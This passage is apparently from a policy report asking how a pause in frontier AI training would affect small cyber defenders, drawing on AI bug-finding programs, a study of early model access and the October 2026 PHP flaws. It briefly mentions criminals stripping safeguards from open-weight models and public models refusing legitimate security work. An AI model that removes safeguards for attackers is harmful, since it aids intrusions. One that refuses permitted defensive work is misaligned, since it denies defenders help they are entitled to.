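Another objection is that attackers deliberately limit the damage they do, because too much would force governments to respond. Murphy and Stone answer that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers misjudge how much damage they will cause. The group behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, later said it had not intended such disruption.

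Murphy and Stone's forecast also assumes that AI will keep improving and that criminals will get models that help them. They state both assumptions without defending them. The second now looks sound, because criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models such as GLM-5.3.

One weakness in this argument is that AI may not reduce every cost of an attack. A criminal still has to collect the money and hide where it came from, and if this takes a few hundred dollars' worth of effort per victim, the smallest organisations may still not be worth attacking. The two cases that Murphy and Stone describe in most detail do not fit their economic model well either. They attribute the Equifax breach to Chinese state hackers and the 2017 WannaCry attack to North Korea, and Equifax was not an obscure target. Both cases are good evidence that slow patching is dangerous, but they do not show that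 criminals used to ignore small organisations because attacking them was unprofitable.

The predicted wave of attacks has not so far appeared in the British figures. In DSIT's latest survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same share as a year earlier and down from 50% the year before that. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, affected 1% of businesses, down from 3%, though the share of charities that suffered ransomware crimes rose from under 0.5% to 1%. DSIT finished its interviews in December 2025, before models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026, so the survey does not measure the effect of the newest models. It also counts only the attacks that organisations noticed and chose to report.

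In the survey, 42% of micro businesses noticed an attack, compared with 69% of large ones. This supports the idea that obscurity still protects small firms, although large firms are also better at noticing attacks. The survey also suggests why small firms spend so little on security. Most businesses reported no measurable cost from their worst attack of the year, and even at the 95th percentile the cost was only £4,000. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that accepting an occasional breach can be cheaper for a company than preventing it. They want governments to step in because much of the damage falls on people outside the company.

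Most of the attacks in the survey did not need a software flaw. Phishing, in which attackers send fake messages to trick staff, reached 38% of businesses, and about half of the businesses that were attacked experienced only phishing. AI can write convincing fake messages even if it can't find software flaws, so a lead in flaw-finding models would affect only some of the threats to small organisations.

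### Hospitals

A hospital cannot close while it repairs its computers. If ransomware locks its patient records or laboratory systems, staff have to postpone treatment or work on paper, and managers are under pressure to pay the ransom. This makes v higher than the hospital's budget would suggest.

Ransomware can cost victims far more than it earns the attackers. WannaCry spread from machine to machine by itself and encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world. According to Murphy and Stone, it caused more than $4 billion in losses and severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service (NHS) for a day. The attackers collected about $250,000. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and computers with the patch were immune.

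Murphy and Stone do not estimate how many patients the disruption harmed, and data from a single day in 2017 is weak evidence of the risk to hospitals now. DSIT surveys businesses, charities and education institutions, so its figures leave out NHS hospitals. In August 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories warned in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences and that hospitals were among the institutions at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter is a forecast rather than a count of attacks, and it comes from companies that also sell AI security tools.

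Hospitals also own many machines they cannot patch themselves. Scanners, infusion pumps and laboratory analysers contain ordinary computers, but hospitals generally have to wait for the manufacturer to test and release an update. They keep such equipment for many years, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Factories have the same problem. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines rely on old software that would not meet Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security standard. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the rest of its network, but this takes staff who know the scanner is there and what it connects to.

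A hospital might have a high q for its office computers and a q near zero for its oldest equipment, and an attacker needs only one way in.

Hospitals probably check their suppliers more carefully than most small organisations. DSIT found that organisations in heavily regulated sectors such as healthcare tended to take a more formal approach, and one healthcare charity said it did due diligence on its suppliers every year. These reviews mostly cover a supplier's procedures and certificates, and are unlikely to find an unknown flaw in its code.

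### Towns, schools and water utilities

A town runs many services on one budget, so security has to compete for money with water supply, rubbish collection and emergency services. A single break-in can affect people who never use the town's website. Sarah Powazek, who directs a public-interest cybersecurity programme at the University of California, Berkeley, told Cybersecurity Dive (*MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*, 2026) that after such attacks "schools close, water stops flowing and public life grinds to a halt".

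Water utilities' control systems are also difficult to update. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the old industrial control systems of municipal water and electric utilities among the fragile parts of American cybersecurity. These computers operate equipment such as pumps and valves, and updating one may interrupt service. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before AI-based defences are widely in place, in which attackers could move faster than defenders can respond using their older procedures.

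American towns have meanwhile lost much of the outside help they had. For more than 20 years the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) gave state and local governments free warnings about attacks, technical details of known intrusions and advice on defence. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security runs it, and the federal government paid for much of it. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The nonprofit paid for the affected services itself for some months, according to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, and the remaining federal funding ended on 30 September 2025. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, called this the planned end of the funding agreement and pointed local governments to its grants and free tools.

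MS-ISAC then began to charge for membership. Its membership fell about 70%, from 18,574 on the day the funding ended to 5,618 in mid-June 2026. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". By Cybersecurity Dive's count, the operator subsidises only 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

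The effect on security is probably smaller than the fall in membership. The operator began by removing governments that made little use of its services, and Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* says that automation has made up for the staff it lost and that its intelligence on attackers has not suffered. That intelligence only helps the governments that still receive it. The warnings do not install patches, but they tell a town which flaws attackers are using, which helps when one part-time administrator has to decide what to update first.

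Cybersecurity Dive reports that insurers take membership into account, so towns that leave may also find it harder to keep affordable cyber insurance.

Federal grants have also become less dependable. The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025, and a year later Congress had not renewed it, according to SC Media's *NASCIO urges Congress to reauthorize grant program and address AI governance*. A coalition that includes NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, had asked for $300 million for the next year, with 80% going to local governments. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew the program in November 2026, citing faster, AI-powered attacks on smaller governments.

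The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which oversees the grants, at first barred recipients from spending them on any MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 it allowed individual services but not membership fees that bundle several together, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). By October, governments could use grants for membership too, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Because the program has expired, this probably helps only governments that still have money from earlier grants.

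Senator Mark Warner has proposed giving MS-ISAC $50 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program*. That is about $2,600 a year for each of the roughly 19,000 organisations he says it used to serve. These cuts happened without a halt, and a halt would not reverse them.

### Small software vendors and volunteer maintainers

A town's billing system or a clinic's appointment software often comes from a small company. The vendor is as short of staff as its customers, and a flaw in its product exposes all of them. An attacker who spends $5,000 building an exploit for software that 200 clinics use has spent $25 per clinic. This lowers c in the inequality for each victim, even without AI, and makes a small vendor a better target than its revenue would suggest.

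Volunteers who maintain open-source code are in a similar position. Murphy and Stone point out that a handful of volunteers or poorly funded developers often maintain projects that run on millions of systems, with very little money for security reviews. They usually test each component separately, although some flaws appear only when several components interact. An attacker with enough money to run AI models could trace those interactions across many projects and understand them better than any one maintainer does.

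Open-source code is public, so both attackers and defenders can check it for flaws. In 2024 Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version reached users. AI tools also found flaws in the web programming language PHP in October 2026. But attackers can see a fix as soon as maintainers add it to the public code, which may be long before users get a new release, as happened with Brotli.

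A small vendor usually keeps its code private, which makes flaws harder for attackers to find but also keeps out volunteers and outside researchers. Secrecy is a limited defence, because hackers sometimes steal private code, as the group Midnight Blizzard did from Microsoft. Unless the vendor pays for a review or runs its own tools, the code may go unchecked until someone attacks it.

Few customers make security a priority when they buy software. In DSIT's survey, only 22% of businesses gave it a lot of weight. Another 38% did not treat it as a major concern because they bought from established companies, and 12% did not consider it at all. Only 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further up the supply chain. One medium-sized business told DSIT that it had pointed out a new customer-records system's lack of multi-factor authentication but bought the system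 anyway.

The fix for a software flaw can take a long time to reach customers. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts internet traffic, that let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and people who ran web servers or browsers could update quickly. But many other products, such as industrial control systems and network firewalls, had a web server built in. Their owners had to wait while each manufacturer rebuilt its software with the new version of OpenSSL, tested it and sent it out. Murphy and Stone say that this took weeks, and that the fix never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

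## How do frontier developers' security tools reach small defenders?

Frontier developers' security tools reach small defenders by four routes. An organisation can get direct access to a restricted model, benefit when someone else uses a model to fix software it already runs, use a security product or web host with a model built in, or use a model that anyone can buy. During a halt, all four routes would stay open because existing models would stay in use, but they would not bring better models.

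### Direct access to restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software and open-source code before criminals had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but did not name them.

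Anthropic promised these participants up to $100 million in usage credits. It also donated $4 million to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, the software that Equifax failed to update. Once the credits run out, participants pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. Reviewing a program would cost $750 if the model read 20 million tokens and wrote 2 million. A small vendor could afford that, but it would also need somebody who could judge the results.

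In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a company that sells appointment software to 200 clinics would be unlikely to qualify. Demand far exceeded the places available. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

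Access has since become easier to get. On 6 October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program covers every paid Claude plan, including individual ones. A consultant who looks after several clinics' computers could therefore apply, though Anthropic still decides who gets in.

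OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for tasks such as proving that a flaw is exploitable. The newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first.

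The tiers differ greatly in practice. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue access refused all of them. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

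OpenAI has also made the most explicit offer to under-resourced defenders. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. Separately, OpenAI said it would approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, including any town that applied.

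A hospital could qualify as a nonprofit or a public body. A small commercial software vendor has a weaker claim, since OpenAI's list of eligible applicants includes governments, infrastructure operators, nonprofits, maintainers and "supporting organizations". A vendor of billing software for towns might count as a supporting organisation, but it would have to persuade OpenAI of that.

OpenAI is also running a pilot with MS-ISAC, the information-sharing centre that lost about 70% of its members after federal funding ended. An initial group of public bodies and water systems gets Daybreak access along with training and hands-on help. This support addresses staff shortages better than credits do, but the towns that left MS-ISAC to save money are the least likely to hear about the pilot.

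Nobody outside the companies can say how many participants are small:

| Program | Participants | Small participants |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Unknown. None of the named launch partners is small |
| Daybreak | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September 2026 | Unknown. OpenAI gives no breakdown by size |
| MS-ISAC pilot | An initial group of public bodies and water systems | Probably most, but OpenAI gives no number |
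| Patch the Planet (OpenAI's open-source program) | 41 software projects by August 2026 | Some, such as cURL. Others, such as Go, have a large company behind them |

GPT-6 Cyber offers a rough estimate of what these participants would miss in a halt. OpenAI released it less than three months after its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of real flaws in programs such as browsers and the Linux kernel, it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the same testing system, it built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, according to ETV Bharat. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the Linux comparison favours GPT-6 Cyber because OpenAI had trained it specially for such work. Still, Red customers would have missed a substantial improvement in one autumn without new models.

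Defenders' losses would also depend on how the agreement defined training. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, so a halt that banned only new pre-training runs would allow more models of this kind. A halt that covered reinforcement learning might block them, and could also block training that makes the tools safer for their users. OpenAI reports that, in tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left services outside its approved scope alone 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor.

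### Fixes made upstream

Most small organisations will never join these programs, but they run Windows, Linux, Chrome and many open-source components. Of the flaws attackers would find in this software, upstream defenders find and fix some first. Small organisations' safety depends partly on that fraction, called the fixed-first share (s).

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to improve security in open-source software and produced the PHP findings of October. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they want. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each suspected flaw, discard duplicates, and write and test a patch. The maintainers decide whether to accept it. Trail of Bits offers selected projects a week of dedicated engineering, and participants also get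 credits for OpenAI's tools.

The engineers check every finding by hand so that the models' many false alarms don't reach maintainers who are already short of time. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in the first week the engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes. By August, OpenAI counted 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted, or about one accepted fix for every six findings. Some of the remaining findings were probably mistakes or duplicates, and others were waiting for somebody to work on them. While findings are waiting, a halt hurts maintainers less than one would expect from the models' test scores, because engineers' time limits the number of fixes more than the models' ability to find flaws does.

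OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.5 to find a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into popular software. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the contest. At least some of the teams had presumably built their attacks on that flaw, and criminals could have done the same. This account comes from OpenAI, and a contest is a favourable example of fixing a flaw before attackers use it, because the entrants' targets are known in advance.

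Newer models have since searched the same software. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. The Linux search, which found 948 flaws, cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. Accounts differ on how many of the flaws have been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners have patched all of them, while ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on others.

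Anthropic finances similar work through a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which gives Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the fund will begin with a small number of larger grants, so a lone maintainer would benefit through one of the funded organisations. Google takes part in Glasswing and also searches shared code for flaws. Its Big Sleep agent found the 2024 SQLite flaw, and its AI-written test programs found a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that contained Heartbleed.

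### What early access did for thirteen large vendors

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a new model raises s. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from its models. He counted the flaws disclosed in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026, covering the six months before and the six months after the launch. His method, difference-in-differences, compares how the counts changed in the two groups, so anything affecting both equally cancels out.

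Glasswing firms disclosed about 29 flaws each per month before the launch and the Chinese firms 0.6, so Mosk compared proportional growth. His equation is

**log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (1 if the firm has access that month, otherwise 0)**

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm effect absorbs permanent differences between firms, and the month effect absorbs whatever changed for everyone. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. Disclosures of the most damaging flaws rose by about 150%. When he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already growing apart.

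Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, such as security vendors, chip makers and banks. The increase was then only about 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from a slight fall to a doubling, though another of his tests, designed for small groups, gives stronger support for a rise. This estimate is lower than the one against the Chinese firms partly because Mosk had to end the comparison in May, as some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The increase measured against the Chinese firms was also smaller in April and May than later.

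The other likely reason is that the 26 firms could buy the best public American models, while the Chinese firms could not. The 40% figure is therefore closer to what a large Western vendor would lose in a halt, since it would still have good models but would miss the next one. But the figure covers only two months, and a vendor probably needs longer to learn to use a new model.

It is unclear whether Mythos caused the whole rise. The firms' own teams went from about 4 publicly credited finds per firm per month to 32, which accounts for a third of the extra disclosures, or two-fifths if uncredited flaws that vendors published count as internal. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from researchers who had no credits in 2024. Public AI tools may have helped outside bug hunters, who had no access to Mythos, but some of the reports may have come from other Glasswing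 partners.

Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The figures cover different groups, since Glasswing had about 50 partners at the time, but the difference is large enough to suggest a backlog of flaws that were found but not disclosed. Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. Vendors fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, as quickly as before, and Linux distributions still took a median of one day to issue fixes. But he could measure only flaws that had been made public, so his data would miss a backlog of unpublished ones. If vendors already know of thousands of flaws that they have not fixed, they could keep raising s for some time after a halt began.

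Mosk found no sign that attackers took advantage of the extra disclosures. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds. This was because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws in these firms' products within three months. Mosk therefore sees no proof yet that defenders pre-empted attacks, although he notes that most of the zero-days used between April and September were probably developed before the launch. There is good evidence that disclosure rose, but none yet that s did.

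Small vendors might also gain indirectly, if bug hunters moved from well-defended code to theirs. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had credits from 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code. But before the launch, the 981 researchers who did most of their work on Glasswing code each found only about 0.02 flaws a month in other vendors' products. At two and a half times that rate, they would find fewer than 30 more flaws a month across all those vendors. Part of the shift may have begun before the launch, and Mosk did not separate small vendors from large ones.

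The study is also limited by how the firms were selected. Anthropic chose the 13 firms because their software matters, so they differ from the rest in more than access. Chinese vendors also publish flaws under different rules, which require them to report flaws to their government within two days. Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the patches, so a higher s at Microsoft may not have helped a town with a low installation rate (q).

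### Features built into security products and hosting

Many small organisations pay an outside provider for protection, as DSIT's survey showed. If the provider's tools improve, its customers benefit without applying for anything.

OpenAI began letting security companies build its models into their products in June, and in August it announced partnerships with 16 major vendors, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. The vendors include CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare, which will use the models to protect their customers (Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists others). By September, OpenAI counted more than 35 products and services with its models built in. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 through security partners, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to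 Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Some of these features only help staff decide what to do. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes CrowdStrike's model as sorting risks in a company's cloud systems and Darktrace's as adding business context to alerts. An organisation with no one to read the alerts gains little from either.

Cloudflare's feature could do more for defenders who are slow to patch. Websites use Cloudflare to carry and filter their traffic. Its product combines that traffic data with OpenAI's analysis to find the flaws that matter now. It then proposes patches and "edge mitigations", which are rules that block an attack inside Cloudflare's network before it reaches the customer's server. A town that takes a month to update its website could have some protection on the first day. These rules wouldn't protect a scanner or pump controller on a hospital's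 or town's internal network, and attackers can sometimes rewrite an attack to get past a filter. OpenAI describes the products as enterprise tools, so customers on cheap plans may not get the same features.

During a halt, these companies could still improve their filters, connect the models to more data and send fixes to all their customers at once. But they would not get the next model, and neither would their customers, including those who do not know that their provider uses AI. A provider could switch to a stronger model from a developer that had not halted, if one were available and the provider's lawyers agreed. Switching would be easier for a large security company than for a town.

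### Models on general release

A small vendor can also buy an ordinary subscription to a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Security, which uses publicly available models to search a customer's code for flaws and suggest patches. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. This may be the only review that a vendor with private code can afford.

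The public models are weaker than the restricted ones and refuse more requests. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview achieved 57% of the attack goals on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders also met high refusal rates because developers cannot easily tell defenders' requests from criminals'. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said the model's safeguards might block some legitimate security work.

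This difference means small defenders could still benefit while training stops. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to sell models as capable as Mythos to everyone, but first needed safeguards that no developer had yet built. Safeguards of this kind are often separate filters, and an agreement could let compliant developers keep improving them. A vendor that moved from Opus 4.8 to a well-guarded Mythos during a halt would get a better tool without a new frontier model.

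Some people argue that slower frontier progress would barely affect ordinary businesses because they do not use the newest models. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* supports this with a finding from the payments company Ramp that AI developers get the vast majority of their business revenue from the top 1% of businesses.

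Neither point proves the claim. Mikhailov's remark is an executive's impression. Ramp's figure shows that a few customers spend most of the money, but a small firm can use the newest model and spend very little. The claim is still plausible, because most UK businesses in DSIT's survey had not adopted any AI tools, and even rich companies are slow. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* reports that four months after the launch of Mythos Preview, many large firms with new security budgets were still debating what to buy.

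If the claim is true, a halt would take longer to affect slow adopters through this route. Suppose a vendor always starts using a model D months after its release. For the first D months of a halt, the vendor would still be adopting models released before the halt began. After that, it would be t − D months of progress behind where it would otherwise have been, where t is the number of months since the halt began. With a 12-month delay, a one-year halt would not directly put the vendor behind, and an 18-month halt would leave it six months behind.

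However, it does not follow that slower progress "changes nothing" for businesses, because the same vendor builds on software from others. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation had Mythos Preview before its launch, so they had no delay in access. A halt would reduce the flaws they find from the start, apart from any backlog, and the vendor would lose the resulting fixes even if it had never used a frontier model.

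### The suspension of Fable 5

A government can also cut access while training continues. After Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its restricted sister model Mythos 5 in June, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all access to both, according to Anthropic. By late August, the company was extending Mythos 5 to more defenders, so its suspension had ended.

Unlike a halt, such an order immediately takes away defenders' best tool, and any security product that depends on it stops working or falls back on an older model. Small vendors with an ordinary subscription had a fallback, since Claude Security had been running on Opus 4.8, which the directive did not name. Teams that had built their work around Mythos 5 had more to lose. Security companies also have a reason to keep several suppliers, because one that can switch models can protect its small customers from such an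 order.

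## Who was protected when AI tools found the PHP flaws of October 2026?

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that let a stranger take over a web server without a password. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell. Researchers using AI models had shown in August how dangerous they were, and PHP's developers then spent ten weeks repairing them in private. The case is the best evidence so far on who benefits when defenders with AI find a flaw first, because Censys, a company that scans the internet, published running counts of how many servers had the fix.

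### What the flaws did

A PHP website builds its pages by running PHP code on a server when a visitor requests them. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular systems for running websites, all depend on PHP. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) cites a W3Techs survey that found PHP on 69.7% of the websites whose server-side language it could identify. The flaws were in PHP itself, so keeping WordPress up to date did not protect a site. They dated back at least to PHP 5.4, released in 2012.

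PHP limits how much memory each visitor's request may use. An attacker can send a request that reaches the limit while PHP is still building some of its internal data. PHP then stops and, as it cleans up, treats the half-built data as complete, which corrupts its memory. A skilled attacker can use the corruption to run commands on the server.

The other flaw begins when an error interrupts a request. PHP frees the memory it was using but keeps a reference to it, and the next request can use that reference even though the memory now holds something else.

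The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) rates the risk highest for servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server through the mod_php module. On those servers, an attacker can exploit the memory-limit flaw before any of the website's own code runs.

### Two years from the first sign to the fix

People noticed the memory-limit problem long before AI tools found it. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs while fixing a finding from a 2024 audit of PHP by the French security firm Quarkslab. The security team suspected that attackers could exploit the problem but found no way to do it.

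Every repair the team considered would have broken existing websites, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions written by outsiders. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

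Earlier in 2026 the foundation scanned PHP with Claude Mythos. The scan apparently did not establish how dangerous the memory problem was, because repairing it became the top priority only in August. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, and twelve days later it reported a way to run code on a server remotely. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported its own findings on 24 August, five days after it began looking.

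The journalist Chang Che reports in ChinaTalk that Calif's researchers used an OpenAI model. But a person decided where to look, as the consultant Daniel Card explains in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). PHP's developers had already seen the weakness. The researchers mainly added proof that attackers could use it, which ended the argument over whether to accept the drawbacks of fixing it.

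Calif needed 12 days to show the danger, and PHP's developers needed another 71 days to publish a fix. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The foundation says it could not have paid for this work without its sponsors. Since 1 July the security team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. A better model would not have shortened these ten weeks by much, unless it could also have chosen a fix compatible with outside extensions.

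### The leak and the first attacks

PHP's developers sent the patches in advance to Linux distributions and to companies that support old versions of PHP, and planned to publish them on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online, with no technical details and some false information, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026). The developers moved the release up a day to 21 October. Calif then published a demonstration video by mistake, and on the morning of 21 October the software company Chainguard released packages containing the fix about six hours early.

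Someone outside the circle already knew something about the flaws by 17 October, when Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on one of its honeypots, decoy servers left exposed to attract attackers. The attempt came through a commercial anonymising network, and Amazon doesn't know how the sender learned of the flaws. The sender may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Amazon could not tell whether the first attempts would have worked on a real server.

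Once the patches were out, the number of attempts grew quickly. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and later millions. Many were probably harmless. In Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, the Czech hosting company Webglobe said it received thousands of requests related to the flaws, mostly from tools that owners use to check their own servers. The article also says PHP's security team found no working exploit among the examples that circulated straight after the release.

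Confirmed attacks took longer to appear. On 24 October attackers broke into a honeypot run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that another researcher called this the best confirmation he had seen. The honeypot used mod_php, the easiest set-up to attack. On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both PHP flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to act.

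Dream, the Israeli firm that had analysed the attack on Taiwan, reported the largest confirmed set of break-ins that day. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026), which summarises a review by the security company Kaspersky, says that attackers compromised 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three appeared to belong to US government networks. The owners had left the devices' administration pages open to the internet. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control, then stole passwords, user lists and private keys.

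Sophos withdrew its claim that attackers had broken into a customer's system, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*, and Palo Alto's research team retracted a report of a break-in at a European government. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro counted millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though some victims may still not know they were attacked.

### Who got the fix, and how soon

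How quickly a website got the fix depended largely on who maintained its server. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) explains that the provider updates PHP on shared or managed hosting, while people who run their own servers must update it themselves.

Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. The same evening it patched versions as old as 5.6, using fixes by the developer Ondřej Surý. Its staff wrote their own fixes for anything older, which took them through the following day. This account comes from Webglobe, which has an interest in looking fast, but the company also admits to problems such as overloaded download servers and brief interruptions to customers' sites.

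*php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), from the host hosting.com, likewise told customers on shared or managed plans that they had nothing left to do. The company uses CloudLinux, which adds the security fix to whatever version of PHP a site already runs. A clinic with a ten-year-old website could therefore get the fix without its owner hearing about the flaw or doing an upgrade that might break the site. Customers who ran their own servers had to patch them.

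Not every host did this much. According to Lupa.cz, some updated only the supported versions and advised everyone else to upgrade. Card also points out that customers on shared hosting could only wait for their provider.

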